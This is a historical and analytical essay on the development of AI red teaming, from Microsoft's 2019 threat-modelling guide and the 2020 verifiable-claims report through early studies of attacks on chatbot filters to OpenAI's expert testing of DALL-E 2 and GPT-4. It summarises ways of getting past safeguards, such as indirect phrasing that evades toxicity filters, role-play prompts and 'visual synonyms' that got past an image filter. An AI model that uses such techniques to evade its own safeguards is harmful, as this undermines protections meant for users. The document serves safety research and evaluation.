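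Marshall and colleagues wrote their guide in November 2019 for Microsoft's security design reviews, where engineers examine a planned product for weaknesses. Security engineers and data scientists seldom have each other's skills, and the guide was meant to let them discuss these threats without the engineers having to become data scientists. It covers products built around machine learning and products that only depend on a service that uses it.

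The first part lists questions for the review. Reviewers start by assuming that someone has already tampered with the training data, and ask how they would notice. To think like an attacker, they ask how they would poison a competitor's data. They then consider how the product could hurt a customer and what trolling would look like. Finally, they trace everything the product depends on, including data suppliers and models built by other companies. Marshall and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a model on oil prices from a well-known website. If an attacker breaks into the website and changes the prices, the model cannot detect the change.

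The second part lists threats, each with defences, a comparable attack on ordinary software and a rating. An attack that makes a classifier return the answer the attacker wants is rated "critical", while one that only makes it return a wrong answer is rated "important". The same distinction applies to data poisoning, which the authors then considered the greatest security threat in machine learning because there was no standard way to detect it. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the threat-modelling specialist Adam Shostack welcomed Microsoft's documents but wanted such models to have names and version numbers so that people could discuss them precisely.

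A review of this kind is not a red-team exercise, because nobody attacks anything. Siva Kumar and colleagues saw the two as complementary, because the risk from an attack depends on how much damage it would do and how likely it is. Developers can use threat modelling to estimate the damage, they wrote, and an independent red team that tries to break in by any means helps to estimate the likelihood. This is roughly right, but a successful break-in shows only that an attack is possible and how much effort it took, not how often real attackers will try.

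It is not clear which company had the first AI red team. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it had established one in 2018, and Microsoft (2025) repeated the date. But in February 2020 Siva Kumar and colleagues, writing from inside Microsoft, named Facebook as the first company with an AI red team and called the subject unexplored for everyone else. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the lead author, was in a position to know, because he founded Microsoft's team, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar* profile. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) says he launched it in 2019. Microsoft may have had a few people attacking its models for some time before anyone thought of them as an AI red team. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) describes regular security assessments of critical systems by a group called the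 Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team.

The evidence that Facebook's team came first is not strong either, since the only source that Siva Kumar and colleagues cite for it is a paper about a collection of faked videos. The team did exist, though, as Meta's staff page *Joanna Bitton* lists one of its engineers in the AI Red Team at Facebook AI Applied Research. According to the RSA Conference speaker biography *Cristian Canton*, the team studied weaknesses arising from the use or misuse of AI in connection with misinformation and election interference. Microsoft's team attacked its machine-learning systems much as a security team would attack any other software. The first two company teams were therefore looking for different kinds of harm. The field was also tiny, and Siva Kumar told CSO Online of a running joke that everyone in it would fit on a 14-foot catamaran.

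### What the 2020 report was for

Red teams had so far worked for the owner of the target. In April 2020, a much larger group, Brundage, Avin and colleagues, suggested in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that red teams' work could also matter to people outside the company. They noted that more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders could seldom tell whether a company followed them. As the report points out, aircraft passengers trust the laws, technologies and institutions that surround flying, not the manufacturer's advertised commitment to safety.

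The 59 authors therefore looked for ways to make developers' statements checkable. They defined a **verifiable claim** as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood of being true people can judge using evidence and arguments. "We store customers' conversations for no more than 30 days" would qualify if somebody could inspect the storage, but "We act in society's interests" is too vague. The authors did not require certainty, and they did not use "verify" to mean formal verification.

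The report recommends ten mechanisms, which it divides by whether they concern institutions, software or hardware.

| Kind | Mechanism | What the report recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | A coalition should set up a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits |
| Institutions | Red team exercises | Developers should run them and share good practices and tools |
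| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties | Developers should try out rewards for people who report such problems |
| Institutions | Sharing of AI incidents | Developers should tell others more about harmful or unexpected behaviour |
| Software | Audit trails | Standards bodies should help decide what records safety-critical systems must keep |
| Software | Interpretability | Developers and funders should support research into how systems reach their results |
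| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers should build and share tools, and measure them against common standards |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Industry and universities should develop security features for AI chips |
| Hardware | Precise measurement of computing power | At least one laboratory should account in detail for a single project |
| Hardware | Computing power for universities | Governments should fund more of it so that academics can check companies' claims |

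The report collects proposals from people with relevant experience and does not test whether the mechanisms work. Some of its leading authors worked at OpenAI and others at Google, so companies whose claims needed checking helped design the checks. Their involvement is a reason to look closely at how much each proposal would reveal, but not to dismiss the proposals, since several would expose those companies to more scrutiny.

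### The proposal for red teaming

In the section on red teaming, Brundage and colleagues first wrote that developers find it difficult to deal with "unknown unknowns", the risks and limitations of their systems that they have not thought of and that a malicious person might exploit. A company testing a pharmacy assistant, for example, can test only for the dangers it has thought of. Brundage and colleagues added that existing red-teaming methods were not good enough for AI.

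The 2020 report "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" defined a red team exercise as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a technical system, an organisation or a plan. Dedicated teams often carry out the exercise, trying to adopt an attacker's mindset and methods. The US government's 2023 definition of AI red teaming uses similar words.

The definition is broader than the one from 2018, which was about attacks. It covers efforts to find flaws without attacking anything, and because dedicated teams only "often" do the work, other people may do it too. It also covers plans and organisations, much as the Defense Science Board counted critics of a plan as red teams. The authors thought exercises should cover the wider setting in which a developer works. A red team for the pharmacy could therefore examine how staff handle complaints about wrong doses, as well as what the assistant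 writes.

Brundage and colleagues next considered who should do the attacking. Developers often fail to foresee how their systems will cause harm, by accident or through deliberate misuse. People who did not work on a system may find it easier to adopt an attacker's skills. The report does not explain why, but the earlier history suggests that people who build something share the assumptions behind it, and an attack often succeeds because one of those assumptions is false. They may also have a stake in the result, as the Japanese commanders did when they rehearsed for Midway.

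"Outside" here means outside the project, not necessarily outside the company. The authors thought a developer with enough money should have its own red-team experts, because AI systems differ so much in their properties and risks. But this makes an outside view harder to keep, since a team that knows a system well is also more likely to share its builders' view of it. The Michigan students had a workable arrangement, as they were outsiders with full access to the code.

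The report states that in 2020 a growing number of industry laboratories had dedicated red teams, and that good practice was at an early stage. The evidence it offers is thin. Its one example of early work is the guide by Marshall and colleagues, which concerns threat modelling, and only two months earlier Siva Kumar and colleagues had found only Facebook working in the field. The report's claim that few AI developers had expertise in threat modelling or adversarial machine learning is better supported, given what the interviews with 28 organisations had shown. For this claim it cites a 2019 talk by one of its authors at the hacker conference DEF CON, listed on the Berkman Klein Center's *Ari Herbert-Voss* page as "Don't Red Team AI Like a Chump".

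#### A community of professionals

Because so few experts were available, the 2020 report proposed trying out a community of AI red teaming professionals from different organisations and backgrounds. The community would focus on one well-defined part of AI that mattered to several organisations. Its members could publish advice on good practice, study particular cases together, hold workshops and argue for helpful policies.

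The 2020 report listed three expected benefits of a shared red team. People who had seen many companies' systems would learn which attacks worked on most of them, and could regularly advise all developers, including those that had not joined. Sharing the cost would give small companies a red team if they could not afford one alone, or a better one if they could. Members would also find it easier to tell each other about security incidents.

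The last of these had a precedent in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods kept by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. Siva Kumar and colleagues had asked for an equivalent for machine learning. Microsoft says it released one, the Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Matrix, with MITRE and others in October 2020.

The report formally recommends that organisations developing AI run red teaming exercises to explore the risks of their systems, and that they share good practices and tools for doing so. This recommendation is more modest than the discussion before it. It does not mention the professional community. It also does not call for developers to publish what their red teams find, which is a curious omission in a report about letting outsiders check developers' claims.

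#### The caveats

The authors limited this part of the report to safety and security because that was what the contributors knew. They noted that red teams could also examine other properties. Red teaming may not suit those properties equally well. Unfair treatment of a group of customers, for instance, may show up only as a small difference in averages across thousands of cases, which a statistical test would be more likely to find than a clever attack.

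The report leaves open how much of AI the proposed community should cover and how it should treat companies' secrets, and it notes that the two questions are related. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, would gain a great deal from sharing what they know about attacks, but they compete fiercely and have valuable designs to protect. A community that covered much more of AI would avoid some of this rivalry, but its members would have less in common to discuss. The report suggests that developers could instead, or in addition, set up shared channels for information that is not secret.

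Competition law is a further difficulty, which the report discusses in an appendix. American courts have consistently refused to accept safety as an excuse for restricting competition. In one case, the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that competition on price would lead to unsafe work. Companies may still collaborate, but a red team that showed each member its rivals' unreleased products would need strict rules about who could see what.

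A footnote gives what may be the most important caveat, which is that if everyone learns from the same community, their methods may become too uniform and could create a false sense of security where they are inadequate. Suppose ten developers test their models with the same attacks and find nothing serious. The public might take the ten clean results for ten separate confirmations. But any weakness that the shared attacks miss would remain in all ten models, so the results would be worth little more than one. Sharing still has advantages, particularly for small companies, and it would be safer if members shared their findings and tools while each team continued to invent its own attacks.

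### How red teaming fits with audits and bounties

The recommendation gave outsiders no way to see a red team's work, but another part of the report suggests one. Brundage and colleagues described third-party auditing as a possible "meta-mechanism", because auditors could assess the quality of the other mechanisms, including red teaming. A developer has legitimate reasons not to publish all of a red team's files, which may contain trade secrets, personal data and instructions for attacks that still work. An independent auditor could read them in confidence and then tell the public whether the developer described its testing accurately.

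An auditor of the pharmacy's assistant could check, without attacking it herself, whether the red team attacked the version that customers use and whether the engineers repaired the faults the team reported. She might also notice that the team had two days for work that needed two months. She would need to recognise good red teaming, and in 2020 nobody had established techniques for auditing AI systems. The 2020 report was also uncertain about who would pay. An auditor who depends on the developer for future business has a reason to be lenient, so the report wanted governments and the public to hold auditors to account as well.

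The report describes red teaming as using a developer's internal resources, whereas bounties bring in people the developer did not choose. Outsiders such as journalists and civil-society groups had already exposed biased systems, but they often had to do so through the press because the developer had no procedure for hearing from them.

The 2020 report did not treat bounties as a substitute for a red team. There may be too few skilled bounty hunters, and some faults take more money and access to find than an outsider has. A badly designed reward may also draw people to the wrong problems. Even a well-run bounty usually starts after release, when customers are already exposed to any faults.

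Bounties also test the red team, an advantage the report does not spell out. Suppose the pharmacy's red team spent a month trying to obtain other people's prescriptions and failed, and a customer then managed it in an afternoon. The pharmacy would learn that its assistant had a flaw and that its red team was not good at finding flaws of that type. Incident reports can serve the same purpose. An auditor who compared them with the red team's findings would have better evidence of the team's quality than any description of its methods.

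### From having a red team to deserving trust

Brundage and colleagues wrote that knowing a laboratory has a red team can potentially make its claims about safety and security more trustworthy, provided that effective red-teaming methods exist and the laboratory demonstrably uses them. The case for including red teaming in the report depends on this inference.

The report's own account of how to support a claim provides a way to test this. An appendix describes Claims, Arguments, and Evidence, a framework engineers use for nuclear plants and aircraft. The claim is a statement about the system. The evidence may come from its design, tests or past experience. The argument, which engineers must state openly, explains why the evidence supports the claim.

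Suppose the supplier of the pharmacy's assistant claims that nobody can use it to obtain another patient's medicine, and offers as evidence that it has a red team. For this evidence to support the claim, the team must have tried to obtain other patients' medicine, been good enough to succeed if success was reasonably easy, and attacked the product on sale, and the supplier must have repaired whatever the team found. The existence of the team establishes none of this. The team might have spent the year on offensive language, or it might have obtained the medicine on the first day and had its report ignored, as former members of the aviation agency's red team believe happened to theirs.

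The first half of the condition was also hard to meet in 2020. In the same pages, the report describes existing methods as insufficient for AI and good practice as being in its early stages. This implies that outsiders should have given a laboratory very little credit at the time for having a red team, so the report was right to say "potentially".

Even so, outsiders might learn something about a company's attitude from the fact that it has a red team, if careless companies did not bother with one. How much they learn depends on how common red teams are among careless companies. In an invented example, 90% of careful companies have a red team but only 30% of careless ones do. Someone who thought a company equally likely to be careful or careless should, on hearing that it has a red team, raise the probability that it is careful from 50% to 75%. If red teams became fashionable, so that 95%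 of careful companies and 90% of careless ones had them, the probability would rise only to about 51%. Red teams did become fashionable. Stanford HAI's *A Few Useful Lessons about AI Red Teaming* (2023), the announcement of a talk by Siva Kumar, stated that every organisation investing in AI had red teams, and named Microsoft, Google, Meta and NVIDIA. The announcement surely exaggerated, but to the extent that it was right, having a red team no longer distinguished one company from another.

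Companies can also describe what their red teams did. Microsoft reported that dozens of experts spent hundreds of hours looking for new risks in its Bing chatbot before releasing it in 2023, and that their findings guided later measurements and protections. This is better evidence than the existence of a team, but it mostly describes effort. If the hours are a total, they could mean 50 people working ten hours each. The team Weissman recommended, four people for six months, would have worked roughly 4,000 hours. Microsoft's account does not include how many serious flaws the experts found or which of them remained at release, so an outsider could not use it to judge how safe the chatbot was.

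To check that a practice is effective, an outsider would need evidence that it finds the relevant kind of flaw. The developer could show that the team had found such flaws in earlier products, and say how many others were discovered only after release. It could also plant a few known flaws without telling the team and report how many the team found.

To check that the developer really uses red teaming, an outsider would need records made at the time. These would include the plan, with the system version and threat model, the team's own report, the list of repairs, and the results of attacking the system again. A marketing summary of the team's report would leave too much out. It would also help to know whom the team answers to and whether its findings have ever delayed a release. The developer could show most of this to an auditor in confidence. If it shows nobody, outsiders have only its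 word, which is the situation the 2020 report was meant to change.

Even complete records would support only a limited claim. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that narrow properties are easier to verify than the general ones people care about most. The supplier might show convincingly that a skilled team failed to obtain another patient's medicine in a month of trying, but this would not show that the assistant is safe. Brundage and colleagues also warned that nobody may bother to check a claim that can be checked, and that people harmed by a technology may lack the power to change anything after a claim turns out to be false. They concluded that regulation would be needed as well.

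### The proposal in 2021

In December 2021, twelve researchers, several of whom had led the work on the earlier report, published *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* in *Science* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021). The paper kept seven of the report's ten mechanisms and dropped the three that concerned hardware. Shahar Avin said in a University of Cambridge press release that the purpose was to let governments and the public tell apart "the trustworthy, the snake-oil salesmen, and the clueless". Having a red team is not enough to distinguish them, since any of the three could have one.

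The article describes red teams more narrowly than the 2020 report did, as professionals who consider a system from an adversary's perspective to find exploitable weaknesses. According to the article, AI red teaming could grow naturally out of the red-team community in computer security, but it would need new kinds of expertise because AI systems depend heavily on data and were becoming more general. For example, a network-security expert may not know how a model might mislead a patient.

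Avin and colleagues also proposed that an independent third party do the red teaming, to get around the problem of competition law. The third party could learn from attacks on many companies' systems without any company seeing a rival's secrets. It would also be less likely than an employee to soften its findings, though it would need enough access to find anything. Avin and colleagues did not develop the idea, and their diagram of the seven mechanisms still places red teaming among developers' internal practices, while audits, bounties and incident sharing appear among the external checks.

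The 2020 report acknowledges a limit on what its proposals could show. Trust in a technology rests mainly on its competence and reliability, but trust in people also depends on their motives, which the report considers mostly beyond the reach of its proposals. A red team's records can show that a developer looked for flaws and repaired them, but they are much weaker evidence of what it will do when a repair would mean giving up a profitable launch.

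The professional community had made little progress by then. According to Avin and colleagues, AI red teams still existed mostly in large company and government laboratories and did not commonly share experience. But more researchers had begun to publish threat models for AI systems, and public discussion of the dangers included the use of large language models to spread disinformation. Broader arrangements for red teaming came later, such as the External Red Team Alliance, through which Microsoft funds outside researchers.

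## The first red-team studies of language models, 2019 to 2022

The 2020 report on verifying AI claims proposed red teams of professionals. Researchers who built chatbots had meanwhile begun to hire cheaper attackers, crowdworkers who do small paid tasks on websites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They were not security specialists, but researchers could hire hundreds of them, record every attempt and count the successes. Red teaming became a kind of experiment, in which a researcher could change the model or the instructions and see what difference it made.

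### Getting past a filter

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019), one of the earliest of these experiments, tested a filter that sorted messages into offensive and safe. The researchers borrowed their method from a secure programming contest. They first trained a filter on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then wrote messages that they considered offensive but hoped the filter would pass. A message counted as offensive if it would be out of place in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. Workers could win up to five points in a game, with two tries at each point. The researchers trained a new filter on the messages that got past the first one and had workers attack again.

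Workers averaged 4.56 points against the original filter, 2.56 in the second round and 1.6 in the third. Retraining the filter explains nearly all of the fall. From the second round on, a message also had to get past the original filter, but this added little difficulty, because fewer than 1% of messages passed the newest filter and then failed the original.

The researchers also asked workers for offensive messages without giving them a filter to beat. About 18% of these messages contained profanity, compared with less than 3% of the attacks in any round. Attackers used figures of speech, negation and knowledge that the filter lacked, such as the fact that many cultures find eating cats offensive. On a measure that penalises both missed offences and false alarms, a filter trained on the ordinary offensive messages scored 41.8 out of 100 against the attacks, while one trained on the same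 number of attacks scored 67.6. Asking people to beat a filter therefore seems to produce more useful test cases than only asking them to be offensive. After three rounds, however, the score on the original Wikipedia comments had dropped from 83.3 to 78.0, mainly because the filter raised more false alarms.

In a final round, workers had to continue a conversation between two people, and their average score went back up to 2.89. A filter that reads one message at a time can't catch a reply that is harmful only in context, such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" after someone has asked whether to hurt themselves.

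### Provoking the chatbot itself

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, moved the attack to chatbots, including versions of BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and their count roughly indicates its size. Crowdworkers tried to goad the bots into saying something unsafe in 14-turn conversations. They labelled each bot reply and guessed what share of the population would object, and three other people then checked the labels. The 5,784 conversations contained 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the bots had written a third of those, so roughly a quarter of what the bots said was offensive.

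The number of unsafe replies depended on the workers as well as on the bots. Many workers started by swearing, which existing filters caught easily. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), an earlier and longer version of the study, reports that when new instructions recommended open questions on sensitive topics, the workers wrote fewer offensive messages and the bots wrote more. Workers also did better with practice and late in a conversation, the latter probably because they had worked out that bot's weaknesses. A red team with poor instructions and short sessions would have made the same bots look safer.

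The researchers then trained a filter on the attacks and placed it between the chatbot and the user. If either said something unsafe, the bot changed the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics. In one test conversation, a person described going to the park to steal things when nobody was looking. BlenderBot replied that this sounded like a lot of fun, while the filtered version suggested talking about Cheetos.

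Human judges rated BlenderBot's replies in 180 test conversations. They considered 55% of the replies safe without a filter and 94.4% safe with the new one. A filter trained only on older data had reached 87.2%, so the attacks added about seven points. The new filter did not make people noticeably less willing to have a long conversation with the bot, which matters because a bot can be safe but useless if it dodges every question.

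The 94.4% figure measures resistance to recorded attacks. The test conversations came from earlier attacks on a range of models, and the filtered bot supplied only the next reply. A live attacker could have tried a new approach after seeing that reply, and would probably have succeeded more often. Bots with filters were also harder to provoke in the live attacks, but Xu and colleagues warned against comparing bots on that evidence because the workers' skill varied over time. They asked whether a 5.6% failure rate under attack was low enough to release a chatbot, but did not answer the question.

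### One model attacks another

Crowdworkers cost money and can think of only so many questions. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used another language model to write the questions. Yu and Sagae (2021) had already used automated methods to provoke problematic responses from chatbots in *Automatically Exposing Problems with Neural Dialog Models*. But Perez and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI laboratory DeepMind, tested on a much larger scale and looked for many kinds of harm.

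In their procedure, a language model, which they called the red model, writes a question, the target answers it, and a classifier judges whether the answer is harmful. The red model was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and the target was a chatbot based on Gopher. The researchers trained the classifier on the conversations that Xu and colleagues had collected, so its standard for what counts as offensive came from crowdworkers.

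The researchers compared four ways of generating questions. In the simplest, they gave the red model the heading "List of questions to ask someone", followed by the number 1, and let it continue. They repeated this until they had 500,000 different questions. Only about 2% of the questions were offensive, but the target model gave offensive replies to 18,444 of the 500,000, or 3.7%.

The second method added five of these questions to the list as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. The red model imitated them, and its new questions succeeded more often while staying about as varied. For the third method, the researchers trained the red model further on the successful questions. This worked about as well as adding examples, but the resulting questions were less varied.

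The last method was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The red model received a reward when its question drew an offensive reply and a penalty when it strayed too far from its earlier way of writing. With the weakest penalty, its questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible". Training had favored these questions because the target tended to reply offensively when asked what it would do if it were invisible.

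Reinforcement learning had a success rate more than ten times that of the simplest method, but it had mostly found one weakness and demonstrated it repeatedly. Weissman had wanted his testers to generalise from each confirmed flaw to others like it, and rewarding a program for repeating a success does little to encourage this. The simplest method's 18,444 failures covered many more subjects, so they would give an engineer more to work on. The repetitive attack is still worth running because a real attacker who finds a weakness will also keep using it. For this reason, Perez and colleagues wanted red teams to use several methods.

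The red models' questions also complemented the human ones. With a somewhat stronger penalty, reinforcement learning produced questions about as varied and as effective as the crowdworkers'. But 36% of the crowdworkers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the red model's. Of the 100 phrases most closely associated with offensive replies from the target, 37 never appeared in the crowdworkers' conversations.

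Checking replies in a different way can reveal different harms. The researchers searched the same 500,000 replies for runs of 13 words copied from Gopher's training data and found them in 1,709. They then generated 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, and 3,206 of the replies contained one. The chatbot gave out a hospital's number as its own, and some of the numbers it gave were real people's mobile numbers. In longer conversations between the red model and the target, offensive replies became more common over time, and each one made another more likely.

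Any count from such a system includes the classifier's mistakes. People can check the replies it flags wrongly, but nobody will look at the harmful ones it passes. Perez and colleagues pointed out that a classifier for hate speech will not detect misinformation. They therefore saw the method as a supplement to human testing, and thought a run with no failures would show low risk only for questions like the ones asked.

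Some failures suggested repairs. For example, the chatbot often told a joke about dyslexic people that appeared 546 times in its training data, and the developers could delete those copies. The researchers left retraining the chatbot on its failures for future work. They also worried that attackers could use the same method, and that an attacker needs only one success, as Weissman had complained on behalf of software vendors. But a developer's own team can ask as many questions as its computers allow, while customers usually face a limit. The team can also compare replies with private training data and, above all, can start before release.

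### Three hundred attackers and four kinds of model

The largest of the early studies came from the AI developer Anthropic. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) examined which safety measures make a model harder to attack and whether larger models are easier or harder targets. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork.

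The researchers instructed the workers to make an AI assistant "behave badly, to get it to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Workers chose their own topics, within their tolerance for upsetting material. They wrote a short description of their plan, then talked to the assistant, usually for one to four turns. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Seeing two replies gave them two chances to get a harmful one, since the same model can answer the same message differently, and their choices also produced training data. At the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately did not define "harmful", and workers did not know which model they were talking to.

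The twelve models came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types. One type was a baseline, and each of the other three had a safety measure.

| Type of model | How it worked | Attacks | Effect of size on the automatic harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Saw one example conversation, so that it would behave like an assistant | 5,152 | No clear trend |
| Prompted | Saw 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 21,957 | No clear trend |
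| Rejection sampling | Wrote 16 replies, of which a second model chose the two least harmful | 3,981 | No clear trend, but hardest to attack overall |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Trained to write replies that the second model scored highly | 7,871 | Larger models were harder to attack |

The second model in the table is called a preference model. The researchers trained it on the workers' choices between pairs of replies, and it learned to score any reply for harmlessness. Most of the pairs came from attacks on the largest prompted model, which is why that type was attacked so often. As in the Facebook studies, the researchers used attacks on one model to defend the next.

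Prompting models with the 14 examples made almost no difference against live attackers, which was surprising because it had made models noticeably less toxic in earlier tests with a fixed list of inputs. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that the fixed inputs were less adversarial than the attackers' inputs. This is some of the best early evidence that red teaming can reveal things a benchmark misses. Rejection sampling worked much better than prompting, although the researchers thought this was partly because the models using it tended to be evasive.

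The study is best known for the finding in the last row, that models trained with human feedback become harder to attack as they grow. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the harmlessness score came from a preference model, and these models had been trained to score well with a preference model. The larger ones may have behaved better, or they may only have been better at getting high scores. The researchers acknowledged in a footnote that they expected these models to do well on the score by design. The workers' own ratings, which don't have this problem, showed no clear trend with size for any type of model, though rejection sampling was still the hardest to attack.

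Workers considered about 35% of their attacks successful, but they were grading themselves, so the researchers had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks on the largest prompted and human-feedback models. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Among the reviewers and the original attacker, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Without the attacker it reached 0.55, the highest figure they found. If reviewers counted 35% of attacks as successes, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two of them disagreed about roughly one attack in five. With this much disagreement, differences of a few points between models mean little.

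The attacks also had gaps. About 50 of the workers made some 80% of them. Mechanical Turk paid by the task, so some workers saved time by reusing one template with different words. The most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech and violence, but attacks that sought help with lying or cheating succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. The models had learned some programming, but the researchers saw no attempts to obtain harmful code. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found that the human-feedback model would produce offensive text if asked to play a malevolent character. The released data contained no attacks of this type.

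Anthropic published all 38,961 attacks. The researchers recognised that somebody could use the attacks to train a harmful model, and that publishing them might expose weaknesses in products already in use. They decided that the benefit to other researchers was greater, partly because few could afford to repeat the work, which had cost at least $60,000 for the crowdworkers alone. They regretted having to decide this largely by themselves, without a neutral forum. They also listed "What constitutes a successful red team attempt?" among the questions the field still had to answer.

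### From breaking in to drawing out harm

That question hardly came up at the University of Michigan in the 1970s. The students had succeeded once they could write in protected memory, and anyone with access to the machine could check whether they had. Weissman's method also assumed a security policy and a boundary that it protected.

The crowdworkers typed into the same box as any other user, and the model answered, which is what its developers built it to do. They did not have to break into anything, because an attack succeeded if the answer was harmful. Perez and colleagues also found offensive replies to entirely innocent questions, with no attacker involved. Later definitions reflect this change. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, treats red teaming as adversarial because the tester intends to elicit undesirable behaviour from the model, and does not require anyone to gain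 access to something forbidden.

Repairs also changed, because a chatbot's tendency to insult people is not in any one place, unlike the faulty routine that the Michigan programmers could find and correct. Retraining makes insults rarer without ruling them out, and even the safest models in Anthropic's study produced some clearly harmful replies. Success rates became so prominent in AI red teaming partly because an owner who can't eliminate a flaw will want to know how often it appears.

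People also had to decide what counted as harm, and each study did this differently. Dinan and colleagues used the standard of a friendly conversation with a stranger, Xu and colleagues asked how much of the population would object, and Ganguli and colleagues let the attacker decide. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or use red-teaming data. They argued that testers construct harmfulness through such choices rather than discover it. This argument is persuasive for offensive language. Xu and colleagues used only English-speaking judges in the United States, and they warned that relying on consensus could miss what offends a minority. In the Anthropic study by Ganguli and colleagues, two-thirds of the 115 workers who answered a survey had a degree, about twice the national share.

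It is less true of other harms. Whether a reply copies 13 words from the training data is a matter of fact that a program can check. Whether instructions for making a drug would work is also a matter of fact, but a crowdworker usually can't tell. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their workers could judge such replies and suggested bringing in specialist organisations. The older kind of boundary also still exists. If someone gets a pharmacy's AI agent to send them another patient's medicine, it is clear without a vote that the attack succeeded.

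### How later models compare

The success rates in these studies come from models that are now several generations old and should not be applied to current ones. Later models seem to be much harder for an untrained person to provoke. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), people without special training tried to draw toxic replies from a model, and none got one that the study's classifier rated as more likely toxic than not. In Anthropic's study two years earlier, crowdworkers had reported success about a third of the time.

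The two figures are not really comparable, since one comes from a classifier and the other from the attackers. The 2024 classifier was also unreliable. It gave a 98.7% probability of toxicity to a reply from Meta's Llama 2 that politely explained that cats cannot be friends with humans. The same study's automated attacks succeeded where its human participants failed, so the models had become resistant to casual provocation but not to all attacks.

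The attacks from 2022 have stayed in use longer than the models they targeted. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list Anthropic's collection among four widely used sets of red-teaming data. Because the attacks have been public for years, a new model may have been trained on them, and a good score could show only that it has learned to refuse those particular requests. The attacks also do little to test AI agents, because the crowdworkers were trying to get a chatbot to say something terrible, and the chatbot couldn't take actions.

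## Outside experts, public events and official definitions, from 2022 to the present

### Specialists test DALL-E 2 and GPT-4

Because crowdworkers could seldom judge technical answers, developers also needed specialists. In 2022 OpenAI began inviting outside specialists to attack its systems before release, starting with DALL-E 2, which turns written descriptions into pictures. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), 23 researchers tested it in February, about two months before its first release. One of their main suggestions was to let only trusted people use it at first. OpenAI agreed, limiting access to about 400 people, including its own staff and selected academics and artists, and barring commercial use. It had been less cautious with GPT-3, an earlier text generator, which it let vetted companies use commercially while scholars were still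 studying the model's bias against Muslims.

The testers also got past DALL-E 2's protection against sexual images. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, report that the testers did this with "visual synonyms", descriptions of one thing that produce a picture resembling another. OpenAI strengthened the protection before release, but the paper does not cover how well the fix worked.

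Other faults were harder to repair. DALL-E 2 drew stereotyped lawyers and flight attendants, as OpenAI's own published examples showed. When OpenAI's researchers tried removing sexual images from the training data, the program made fewer pictures of women in general. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a later change that made the program's pictures of people more varied, and links the company's improvements to what it learned from early users. Those users had made over 3 million images by mid-May, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), far more than 23 researchers could have examined.

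The restricted release therefore served partly as red teaming. Miles Brundage, who had led the 2020 report and was now OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that "there's a lot you can't predict". He also said some colleagues were keen to release the program because competitors were catching up. In May OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 new users a week, so the limit of 400 lasted only weeks.

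OpenAI ran a larger exercise for GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023. The company finished training the model in August 2022 and started recruiting testers the same month. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, reports more than 50 testers from fields such as chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, computer security, law, education and health care. For the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them, including a Kenyan lawyer and an English teacher interested in what students might stop learning.

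Each tester spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If 50 people worked on these terms, the exercise took between 500 and 2,000 hours and cost between $50,000 and $200,000 in fees. The upper figure of 2,000 hours is about half of what Weissman recommended for a single operating system, even though GPT-4 could discuss almost any subject.

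OpenAI began with guesses about where the greatest risks lay. The experts tested those areas, the company added safeguards, and the experts tested again. They worked first with an early version that had few safeguards, then with versions whose safeguards were still in development. OpenAI found that specialists struggled to get useful results from the raw model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. OpenAI's own staff tested the launch version on March 10, four days before release. Most of the outside evidence therefore concerns earlier versions of the model than the one customers received.

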